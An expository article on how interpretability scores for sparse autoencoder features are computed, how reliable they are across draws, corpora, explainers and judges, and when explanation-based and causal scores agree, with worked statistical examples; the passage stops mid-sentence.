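# Reporting standards for interpretability evaluations, and when causal and explanation-based scores agree

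## The two kinds of score and what agreement between them means

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. Most recent work concerns large language models, which generate text. A typical finding is that a particular component of the model handles a particular concept, and researchers judge such findings in two main ways. An explanation-based score measures how well a written description of the component predicts when the component becomes active. A causal score measures how changing the component affects the model's output. How far a good result on either score shows that researchers understand the component depends on whether the two kinds of score agree, and agreement can mean several different things.

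### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and rewrites that list layer by layer, until the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and a neuron is a single position in one of these lists. Explaining the model neuron by neuron mostly fails because most neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they activate in largely unrelated contexts (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*).

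A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to get around this problem. It takes the model's activations x at one token and rewrites them in two steps:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the W and b terms are learned weights. The list h is much longer than x. Training penalises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction x̂. In the standard design, it also penalises the total size of h, so that only a few entries are nonzero on any given token (fewer than 60 in the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied). Each entry of h is a feature, which some papers call a latent. The entry's value is the feature's activation on that token, and the matching column of W_D is the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction. So a feature has a reading side, which determines when it activates, and a writing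 side, which determines what it adds to the model's state.

The best-known example comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They found a feature that activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, which is evidence about the reading side. Anthropic then turned up the feature's strength and reported in *Golden Gate Claude* that the model's answers began to focus on the bridge, which is evidence about the writing side.

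A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour, such as completing "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the city of" with "San Francisco". The components may be neurons, SAE features or whole sub-units of a layer.

### How an explanation-based score works

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced the three-step procedure for neurons, and other researchers applied it to SAE features.

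First, the researchers run a large body of text through the model and record where the feature activates. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens. Next, they show some of the activating passages to another language model, the explainer, which writes a short description such as "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge". Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) by default used the ten passages with the strongest activation. Finally, a judge, also a language model, uses the description to predict the feature's behaviour on new passages. The score measures how well the predictions fit.

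Four versions of that last step matter here. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues devised, the judge predicts how strongly the feature activates on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations, which measures how closely they rise and fall together. In detection, the judge only labels whole passages as activating the feature or not. Detection is usually scored by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting half. If the judge labels 8 of 10 activating passages and 1 of 10 inactive ones as activating, the AUC is (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85.

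Fuzzing applies the same yes-or-no question to single tokens. The judge sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing largely to reduce costs. They estimate that detection scores for 100,000 features cost about $590 with an open 70-billion-parameter judge, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. They also recommend using detection and fuzzing together, because a description that names the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

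*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) defines purity, which swaps the roles by using the feature as the classifier. The judge rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the described concept, and the researchers discard the doubtful 1s. They rank the remaining passages by activation strength and compute average precision, which is highest when all the concept passages are at the top. Suppose the four strongest passages are, in order, concept, concept, unrelated and concept, and there are no other concept passages. The precision at each concept passage is 1, 1 and 3/4, and the purity is their mean, 0.92.

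| Score | What it compares | Range | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicted and actual activation on each token | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Detection | Judge's verdict on a passage and whether the feature activates there | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Judge's verdict on marked tokens and whether the marks are right | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Purity | Feature's activation strength and the judge's rating of the passage | 0 to 1 | The share of rated passages that express the concept |

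Two papers can use the same name for different computations. The interpretability score in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a form of detection, but it is calculated as the simple share of passages that the judge gets right. The chance score therefore depends on the mix of active and inactive passages. If four in five are inactive, a judge that always answers "no" scores 0.8. Definitions can also be inconsistent within a single paper. van der Ben and colleagues define simulation token by token, but their printed prompt has the judge give one number per text. Their appendix describes fuzzing with masked tokens, but the tokens in the prompt are marked instead.

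### How a causal score works

Every causal score starts from an intervention. A researcher runs the model, overwrites or adjusts some activations partway through, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation.

Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value: zero, its average over many texts, or a value from another prompt. To test the Golden Gate feature this way, one would subtract its contribution from the model's state and measure how far the probability of "San Francisco" falls on prompts about the bridge. A large fall suggests that the model relied on the feature.

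Activation patching is the form of ablation that replaces a component's activation with its activation on another prompt, usually one chosen to differ in a single respect. For example, a researcher can store a component's activation as the model runs on "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the city of", substitute it when the model runs on "The Brooklyn Bridge is in the city of", and see whether the answer moves from New York towards San Francisco. This gives a more specific result than deleting the component, because everything the two prompts share stays the same.

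Steering adds instead of replacing. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the new state is

x_steer = x + (α · m_f) · v_f

where v_f is the feature's direction, m_f a natural scale for it (for instance its largest recorded activation) and α a multiplier that the experimenter chooses. Golden Gate Claude is steering of this sort. To turn the result into a number, Wang and colleagues used a benchmark called AxBench, in which a judge model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on three counts: whether the concept appears, whether the answer follows the instruction, and whether the text is fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a zero anywhere brings the score to zero. A model that brings up the bridge whatever the question could therefore earn full marks for the concept and still score nothing.

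Other researchers measure steering differently. Puri and colleagues count the share of continuations that express the described concept, take the best share over several steering strengths, and rescale it so that 0 means no gain over switching the feature off and 1 means that every continuation contains the concept. Paulo and colleagues measure how much the probability a judge model assigns to the description rises when the judge is given text written by the steered model. They compare interventions only at equal strength, defined by how far each one shifts the steered model's next-token probabilities, because a strong enough push makes any model repeat itself in ways that are trivially easy to describe.

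For circuits the standard causal score is faithfulness. The researcher keeps the circuit intact, replaces everything outside it, and checks how much of the original behaviour survives. A common normalisation is

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_ablated) / (m_full − m_ablated)

where m is some measure of the output, such as the gap in log-probability between the right and the wrong city. If the gap is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.3 with only the circuit left running, the faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. The result depends on the kind of replacement, and a different choice can even reverse the order of two competing circuits.

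Puri and colleagues use "faithfulness" differently, as the name of their steering measure. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about explanations of model decisions in general, calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction, and plausible if it merely convinces people. The piece also describes erasure tests, which delete the parts of the input that an explanation ranks as most relevant and check whether the decision changes. These tests intervene on the input text, whereas circuit researchers intervene on the model's internals.

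### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if it stays about the same when somebody repeats or changes an arbitrary part of the procedure, such as the random draw of passages the explainer sees. It is valid if it measures the property people take it to measure. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, a detection test that always compares a feature's ten strongest passages with random text might give very consistent scores and still fail to measure most of what the feature does.

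*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the Golden Gate feature's activations have no relevance to the bridge, and that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. If that is right, a high score on the strongest examples would be reliable but not valid, because it would not show whether the name fits the rest of the feature's activations. Causal scores can also lack validity. Setting an activation to zero may put the model into a state that no real text produces, and the damage to the output is then weak evidence of what the component normally does.

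Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies two tests from psychology to AI benchmarks. Convergent validity requires that different measurements of one property correlate with one another, and discriminant validity requires that they correlate more with one another than with measurements of something else. Results from Paulo and colleagues provide a small check of convergent validity for explanation-based scores. Across 81 feature descriptions, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

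Agreement between explanation-based and causal scores is another convergent check only if both are supposed to measure the same property. If the inputs that activate a feature don't always match its effects on the model's output, the two scores might correlate weakly even though both are valid.

### Measuring repeatability and agreement

The usual number for reliability is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

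ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The numerator of the ICC is the between-feature variance, which measures the stable differences between features. The within-feature variance measures how much one feature's score varies over repetitions. If three features score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 on one draw of passages and 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3 on another, each feature's two scores differ by 0.2, so the within-feature variance is 0.02. The features' averages are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which have a variance of 0.04. Noise accounts for 0.01 of that (half of 0.02, since each average uses two scores), so the between-feature variance is 0.03 and the ICC is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.02) = 0.6.

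van der Ben and colleagues call values of 0.75 and above good, values from 0.50 to 0.75 moderate and anything lower poor. The estimate can fall below zero. If the three features scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on the first draw and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on the second, the ICC would come out at −1, although the average score is 0.6 both times. A paper that reports only the average would show perfect stability.

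For agreement between two different scores, several studies use Kendall's tau, which looks only at order. Take every pair of items and ask whether both scores put the same member of the pair on top:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose an interpretability score ranks four SAEs A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a steering score ranks them C, A, B, D. The rankings conflict on two of the six pairs (A and C, B and C) and match on the other four, so tau is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means conflicts are as common as matches, and −1 means a complete reversal. Wang and colleagues use a variant, tau-b, which corrects for ties.

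### Three levels of comparison

Some studies compare the two kinds of score for a single explanation by checking how well it predicts a feature's activations and whether steering the feature produces what the explanation describes. The FADE measures of Puri and colleagues allow this comparison because purity and their steering measure both start from the same explanation.

A comparison can also use two descriptions of the same feature. Paulo and colleagues wrote one description of each feature from the passages that activate it and another from the effects of intervening on it, then compared the fuzzing score of the first with the intervention score of the second. In one of their examples, a feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, makes the model produce words related to reputation. They found no simple account of the inputs that activate this feature, and its detection score is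 only 0.6, but its effect on the output is easy to describe. Somebody who had only the input description might conclude that the feature is not interpretable. The two scores can therefore disagree even when both descriptions are true.

The broadest comparison is between scores for whole SAEs. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models, gave each an overall interpretability score and an overall steering score, and asked whether the two scores ranked the SAEs similarly.

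Agreement between scores across whole SAEs does not imply agreement across the features within one SAE, or the reverse. Suppose one SAE has three features with interpretability scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and steering scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, while another has three with interpretability scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and steering scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Within each SAE, the more interpretable features have lower steering scores. Yet the second SAE has higher averages for both interpretability (0.9 to 0.7) and steering (0.7 to 0.4), so a comparison of whole SAEs would find perfect agreement. Averages can be enough for choosing an SAE training method, but choosing a feature to steer with requires results for individual features.

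### Why unreliable scores hide agreement

Noise in either score lowers the correlation that a study can observe. Write each measured score as a true value plus an error. If the errors are independent of the true values and of each other, they add nothing on average to the covariance of the two scores, but they do inflate the variance of each. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so it shrinks:

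observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the square root of their product is about 0.63. Two scores that measured exactly the same property would then correlate at only 0.63, and a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.38. Kendall's tau is lower, since a correlation of 0.63 corresponds to a tau of about 0.44 if the scores are roughly normally distributed.

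This matters in practice because single-feature reliabilities can be far below 0.5. When van der Ben and colleagues varied only the random draw of passages, the ICC of detection was 0.18 on the smaller of their two models. If the causal score has a reliability of 0.8, the ceiling on the observed correlation drops to about 0.38. An observed correlation of 0.2 would then imply a true correlation of about 0.53, compared with 0.32 if the reliabilities were 0.5 and 0.8. A weak correlation reported without the reliabilities therefore doesn't show that the two properties diverge.

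The formula depends heavily on the errors being independent, and studies in this field often break that assumption. If one judge model rates both the natural passages and the steered outputs, a judge that interprets a description too generously will raise both scores. A badly worded description can lower both. These shared errors add to the covariance, so the observed correlation may exceed the supposed ceiling, and some of the apparent agreement then comes from the judge or the wording.

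An SAE's average score can be more or less reliable than the single-feature scores that go into it. In the example with an ICC of 0.6, the variance was 0.03 between features and 0.02 within them. If the score is averaged over 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, the noise in each average has a variance of (0.03 + 0.02) / 100 = 0.0005. If the true averages of the SAEs have a variance of 0.002 (a standard deviation of about 0.045), the reliability of the SAE-level score is 0.002 / 0.0025 = 0.8, compared with 0.6 for single features. If the SAEs are nearly alike, with a standard deviation of 0.01, it falls to about 0.17. Averaging also reduces only the errors that vary from feature to feature. A different text corpus or a more lenient judge can shift the scores of every feature in an SAE the same way, and adding features will not cancel that shift.

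## How far explanation-based scores repeat when the procedure changes

The detection ICC of 0.18 quoted above comes from an experiment in which van der Ben and colleagues varied one part of the scoring procedure at a time and recorded the effect on the scores. They conclude that the procedure affects scores more than the type of SAE does, so differences between papers may reflect procedure. Their warning about comparing papers is well supported, but their claim about SAE types is weaker. For most scores, a new draw of passages almost completely reorders the top features, but comparing whole SAEs on the same passages is probably much more reliable than the paper implies.

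### What changed and what stayed fixed

The smaller of the two models, Pythia-160M, has 160 million parameters and a public SAE with 16,384 features. The larger, Apertus-8B, is a Swiss multilingual model, for which the researchers trained their own SAE with 65,536 features. They aimed for about 250 active features per experiment, though the draw experiment on Apertus had only 159. By default Gemini Flash, a small commercial model from Google, described each feature from its ten strongest passages in the Pile, a large mixed text collection. Gemini Flash was also the judge throughout. The researchers then varied four things:

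- **Corpus:** the Pile, C4 (general web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code, with new descriptions and new scores on each.
- **Draw:** five random draws of ten passages from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly, again with new descriptions and scores.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, working from the same ten passages.
- **Paraphrase:** the original description and three rewordings, on the same test passages.

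The ICCs were as follows, with Pythia before the slash and Apertus after it:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

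Rewording a description has little effect on how well scores repeat, except for fuzzing. Changing the passages has a large effect, with every ICC in the corpus and draw rows below 0.5. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws produced the same description ("Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions"), but their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The researchers therefore advise against using the similarity of descriptions as a shortcut for testing stability.

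The corpus row is harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently in different kinds of text. One Pythia feature got a description about bacteria and infection on the Pile, and one about computer viruses on GitHub code. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this point but add that reliability is poor even between the Pile and C4, where specialisation is an unlikely explanation. The corpus also determines which features researchers can score. Of the sampled Pythia features, 258 activated somewhere in the Pile sample and only 215 in the Wikipedia sample.

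### A low ICC need not mean large errors

The ICC is a ratio, so it falls when the noise grows and also when the features become more alike. The paper's appendix lists the standard deviation of the scores in each draw. Combining these with the ICCs separates the two causes:

| Score under new draws | ICC | Spread between features | Error within a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, Pythia | 0.18 | 0.024 | 0.051 |
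| Detection, Apertus | 0.07 | 0.013 | 0.047 |
| Fuzzing, Pythia | 0.35 | 0.028 | 0.038 |
| Fuzzing, Apertus | 0.16 | 0.015 | 0.034 |

Detection has a slightly smaller error on Apertus than on Pythia, but its ICC is less than half as large because the Apertus features differ less from one another. The typical error is small, at about 0.05 AUC. A single changed verdict moves the AUC by that much, since the test used ten activating and ten inactive passages.

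That suggests a remedy. If the noise is independent from draw to draw, averaging each feature over n draws gives a reliability of

n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

For detection on Pythia, four draws would raise the reliability from 0.18 to 0.46, and 14 would raise it to 0.75, the paper's threshold for "good". Reaching that threshold on Apertus would take about 40 draws. The five draws on Pythia already required some 6,000 calls to a language model, so repeating draws is practical for a few hundred features but not for millions.

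The table only partly supports the paper's conclusions about individual scores. van der Ben and colleagues call detection the most stable score overall and fuzzing unreliable under every change. Detection is the most stable when the corpus or the explainer changes, but fuzzing has the highest ICC on both models under new draws, the factor they recommend testing by default.

This is a weak defence of fuzzing as they ran it, because its average under new draws was between 0.52 and 0.54, barely above the chance level of 0.5, so the scores contained very little signal that could repeat. Other implementations score far higher. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) recomputed stored fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features. Chen found an average balanced accuracy of 0.84, where chance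 is also 0.5. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and test items differ. Chen also found that flaws in the test items make high scores easy to get. Still, the poor results for fuzzing may be due to one implementation rather than to the method.

### A shift that all features share

Simulation and purity have a different problem, which is visible in the average score of each draw:

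| Average score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |
| Purity, Pythia | 0.554 | 0.623 | 0.485 | 0.394 | 0.302 |
| Purity, Apertus | 0.559 | 0.610 | 0.460 | 0.398 | 0.283 |

If each feature's noise were independent, the averages over 239 Pythia features would differ by only about 0.02 from draw to draw, but the simulation averages span 0.65. They also fall in the same order on both models, which have no features in common, so something in the procedure must have moved the scores of nearly all the features together. For example, a random seed may have picked the same ranks, in the same order, from every feature's list of 100 passages. Van der Ben and colleagues don't identify a cause. They describe average scores as stable across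 most conditions, but these two scores weren't stable under new draws.

The shift affects the ICC because the version used for draws counts it as variation within each feature. Subtracting each draw's average raises the simulation ICC from −0.02 to roughly 0.12 on Pythia and from −0.05 to 0.04 on Apertus. The corresponding values for purity are about 0.12 and 0.01. All of these are still poor, and they mean that feature rankings from different draws are close to unrelated. The paper interprets the negative simulation values as rankings that are less consistent than chance, but the adjusted values don't show that the rankings tend to reverse.

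Much of the remaining simulation noise could come from small samples. If the researchers used the simulation prompt as printed, with one number per text, each correlation is based on very few numbers. Correlations between two unrelated lists have a standard deviation of about 0.33 with ten texts and 0.23 with twenty. The simulation scores within a draw had similar standard deviations, between 0.21 and 0.35. A token-by-token simulation might be considerably more reliable.

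Chen found a milder shift between two kinds of passage. With a single judge, simulation scores were higher on Neuronpedia's short stored snippets than on natural stretches of text for 44 of 49 features. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, so the features kept much of their ranking. The natural passages also differed from the snippets in length and composition, so the shift is hard to attribute to one cause.

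### Which features come out on top

A shift common to all features can't change which ones rank highest, so the top-k results are the better evidence about rankings. van der Ben and colleagues take the top k features under two conditions and divide the number in both lists by the number in either, which gives the Jaccard overlap. They then divide by the overlap expected by chance, k / (2N − k) for N features. The result is the lift, and a lift of 1 is chance level. For the top ten, again with Pythia before the slash:

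| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.68 / 0.97 | 4.34 / 9.22 | 2.81 / 1.65 | 3.85 / 4.57 |
| Draw | 0.82 / 0.97 | 2.09 / 0.99 | 6.19 / 4.52 | 1.68 / 2.22 |
| Explainer | 12.15 / 6.07 | 2.56 / 6.07 | 8.58 / 8.60 | 20.83 / 3.82 |
| Paraphrase | 28.22 / 43.76 | 42.87 / 43.76 | 9.25 / 12.07 | 42.87 / 30.20 |

In the Pythia draw experiment, two lists of ten features chosen at random would share 0.4 features on average. The detection lists shared about one, and the fuzzing lists shared two or three. After a paraphrase, the detection lists shared about nine.

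So a researcher who picks the ten "most interpretable" features from one draw, for steering or closer study, would pick mostly different ones from the next draw. This is the strongest result in the paper, and it holds despite the objections to the ICCs.

The exact lifts are less trustworthy because detection scores move in steps of 0.05. This leaves many features tied, so the tie-breaking rule partly determines which ones make the top ten. That may be why detection on Pythia has an ICC of 0.75 across explainers but a lift of only 2.56, with a confidence interval from 0 to 8.58.

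### The Stability Check, with an example

van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers test the reliability of their own scores before they interpret a difference as a fact about SAEs. In this Stability Check, a researcher scores the same features several times, changing one factor only, and computes the ICC and the top-k lift. The ICC should be at least 0.5 and the lift at least 2. Their separate checklist of details to report asks for at least one of these numbers.

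Here is the check on four invented features over three draws:

| Feature | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

The within-feature variance is 0.01. The four averages have a variance of 0.033, and subtracting the noise contribution of 0.01 / 3 leaves a between-feature variance of 0.03. The ICC is therefore 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75. A and B are the top two in every draw, so the Jaccard overlap is 1. Chance level is 2 / (8 − 2) = 0.33, so the lift is 3, and the scores pass on both counts.

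If every score in draw 2 is lowered by 0.3 and every score in draw 3 by 0.6, each draw still ranks the features exactly as before, and the lift is still 3. But the average within-feature variance rises to 0.10. Noise alone would then produce a variance of 0.10 / 3 = 0.033 between the feature averages, which is all the variance there is, so the ICC drops to 0. A version of the ICC that first removes each draw's average gives about 0.68 with or without these shifts.

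Researchers could make the check more informative by reporting the draw averages beside the ICC. A low ICC with a high lift suggests a shared shift, which makes comparisons between papers unreliable but doesn't affect the choice of features. A low lift means the choice of features won't replicate. Passing both tests doesn't make a score valid, because SAEs trained on random networks also score well, a finding that Chen cites.

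### Does the procedure matter more than the type of SAE?

For the comparison with architecture, van der Ben and colleagues scored three types of SAE with everything else fixed: a standard one, a BatchTopK SAE (which keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of tokens) and a Matryoshka SAE (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). They then estimated what percentage of the variance in scores comes from each source:

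| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives somewhat different ones (for instance, 59% instead of 50% for draws in simulation on Pythia), but the figure for architecture is small in both.

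It's unclear what the percentages measure, but they seem to include a good deal of variation in individual features. In the statistical model as written, each corpus or draw adds one fixed amount to the score of every feature. The variance of the simulation averages on Pythia is about 16 times larger across draws than across corpora, so under that model draws should have a far larger share than corpora, but the table lists 50% for draws and 38% for corpora. Similarly, paraphrasing gets 57% of the variance in fuzzing on Apertus, although the four averages all lie between 0.514 and 0.528.

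If so, the comparison is uneven. Features in different SAEs don't correspond to one another, so architecture can contribute only through differences between average scores, while the other sources also contribute through changes in individual features' scores. Architecture's share is therefore almost guaranteed to be small.

Comparing averages with averages gives a different result. In simulation on Pythia, the averages for the three SAE architectures are 0.602, 0.682 and 0.756. The standard deviation of the averages is 0.08 across architectures, 0.06 across the four corpora and 0.24 across the five draws. Architecture matters slightly more than corpus, and much less than the unexplained shift between draws. For detection, the standard deviations are 0.012 for architecture, 0.013 for corpus and 0.007 for draws.

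### What averaging can and cannot fix

For detection on Apertus, averaging over 159 features removes almost all the noise in single-feature scores. The draw ICC is 0.07, among the lowest in the first table, but the five averages range only from 0.599 to 0.604.

The general case is easier to see with the average score of an SAE s under a procedure c split into parts:

average = Q_s + C_c + I_sc + noise / √n

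Q is the SAE's own level, C is a shift that the procedure gives to every SAE, and I is an interaction between the SAE and the procedure, such as a corpus that favours one SAE. The number of features, n, affects only the last term.

If two papers each score one SAE by simulation, using different draws, the draw's shared effect, C, doesn't cancel when their scores are compared. With a standard deviation of 0.24 per draw, the difference between the papers would have a standard deviation of about 0.34 from the draws alone. The largest gap between SAE types on Pythia, 0.154, would be too small to distinguish from that noise. C does cancel if one paper scores both SAEs on the same draw. With 250 features and a standard deviation of about 0.27 between features, the noise in the difference is then about 0.024, plus whatever the interaction adds.

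The two models in the study give a rough idea of the interaction. The Pythia simulation average minus the Apertus average is 0.055, 0.068, 0.063, −0.004 and 0.004 in the five draws. This difference varies by about 0.07, while the averages vary by around 0.6. The evidence is indirect because it compares SAEs from different language models, but it counts against van der Ben and colleagues' claim that a comparison on one corpus and one draw can't reliably reveal a difference in architecture. Their appendices contain the averages used here but no estimate of reliability for whole SAEs. They also didn't score the three SAE types on several draws or corpora, which would have measured I.

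Even comparisons within a single paper call for caution. The appendix contains four runs of nominally the same set-up on Apertus (the BatchTopK SAE, the Pile, and Gemini Flash as explainer and judge). Three of them have detection averages between 0.694 and 0.703, but the fourth, from the explainer experiment, has 0.617. Each experiment sampled its own features, but chance differences between samples of 250 would be around 0.01, so some unrecorded detail of the procedure evidently moved the average by about 0.08. BatchTopK beats Matryoshka by the same amount in the architecture experiment (0.700 to 0.619), so it's hard to be sure that this gap comes from the SAEs themselves.

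### Changing the judge

van der Ben and colleagues left the judge out of their experiments and list this as a limitation. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, provide a direct test. They propose a training penalty, called C²R, that discourages several features from sharing one concept, and they compare it with four existing types of SAE on the small open model Gemma 2 2B. They computed a detection-style score with GPT-5-mini as the judge and then again with the larger GPT-5:

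| SAE type | Average, GPT-5-mini | Average, GPT-5 | Correlation between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| C²R | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.94 |
| BatchTopK | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.89 |
| OrtSAE | 0.920 | 0.915 | 0.81 |
| Matryoshka | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.89 |
| TopK | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.94 |

GPT-5 scores every SAE type slightly lower, by 0.002 to 0.009, but their order stays the same. Both the shift and the interaction, as defined above, are therefore small. However, most of that order probably means little. When Jin and colleagues retrained four of the types with five random seeds each, the average scores lay within 0.0014 of one another, with margins of 0.005 to 0.012. In the table, only TopK, which they did not retrain, trails the leader by more than such margins under both judges. Matryoshka does so only under GPT-5.

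The two judges also come from the same company and may make similar judgments. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5-mini less on features than on single passages. Three annotators matched 97.3% of its predictions, but the correlations between their feature scores and the model's were 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86. If most test passages are inactive, the annotators and the model can easily agree on nearly all of them and still disagree about which features have good descriptions.

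Judges from different companies can differ more in their average scores. In the Neuronpedia data that Chen recomputed, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.864 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.812 on the same 500 features. That difference of 0.05 is slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst SAE types in the C²R table. Two papers that each used a different one of these judges could therefore report a difference between SAEs where there was none. Stored scores can also be ambiguous, since the score displayed on Neuronpedia differed from the one Chen recomputed for 112 of 1,001 runs.

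Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed the description to isolate the judge's effect on the scores. Their judge sees five passages, four of which activate a feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. On 56 features, the scores of four larger models from different companies correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with one another and at 0.77 to 0.84 with human scores. Llama 3.1 8B picked the right passage only 27% of the time, against 20% by guessing, and its scores correlated at only 0.58 to 0.65 with those of the other models. Judges therefore seem largely interchangeable for ranking features once they are good enough at the task, but a small model can fall below that level.

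All of these tests changed the judge while keeping the features fixed, and none also varied which passages were drawn. Their correlations are close to the paraphrase results for detection and far above the results for redrawn passages, which suggests that a new judge reorders features much less than new passages do. The choice of judge matters more when features must meet a fixed pass mark. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.6-Sol rescored 250 features that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already judged. The two models agreed on whether a feature passed for 87.1% of features on one score and 80.4% on the other.

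## Control tests of explanation-based scores

Van der Ben and colleagues measured variation across draws and corpora, which concerns reliability. To test validity, researchers compute the score in a control case where the property of interest is absent and see whether it drops. If it stays high, a high score is poor evidence of the property. Suppose 90% of features from a trained model pass some threshold, but so do 85% of features from a model that has learned nothing. A pass then multiplies the odds that a feature comes from the trained model by only 90/85, or about 1.06.

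### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, removed the language model's training. They took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each. The versions differ in their weights and in their token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer:

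| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | The model's own random starting values | Random |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Random |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, as above | Learned |
| Noise control | Learned | A new random vector at every occurrence of a token |

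Llama 3.1 70B wrote and judged the descriptions for 100 features sampled from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. Noise in single-feature scores probably doesn't explain the overlap, since averaging over 100 features largely cancels it.

The overlap doesn't hold for every model. Randomised versions of small models such as Pythia-70M scored relatively low, and Heap and colleagues note that Anthropic researchers had earlier found a clear gap in one-layer models. Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment with several random seeds only on Pythia-70M. But on Pythia-1B, the features of a very small SAE with only four active features per token scored about the same as those of the default SAE, even though the small SAE reconstructed the model's activations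 much worse.

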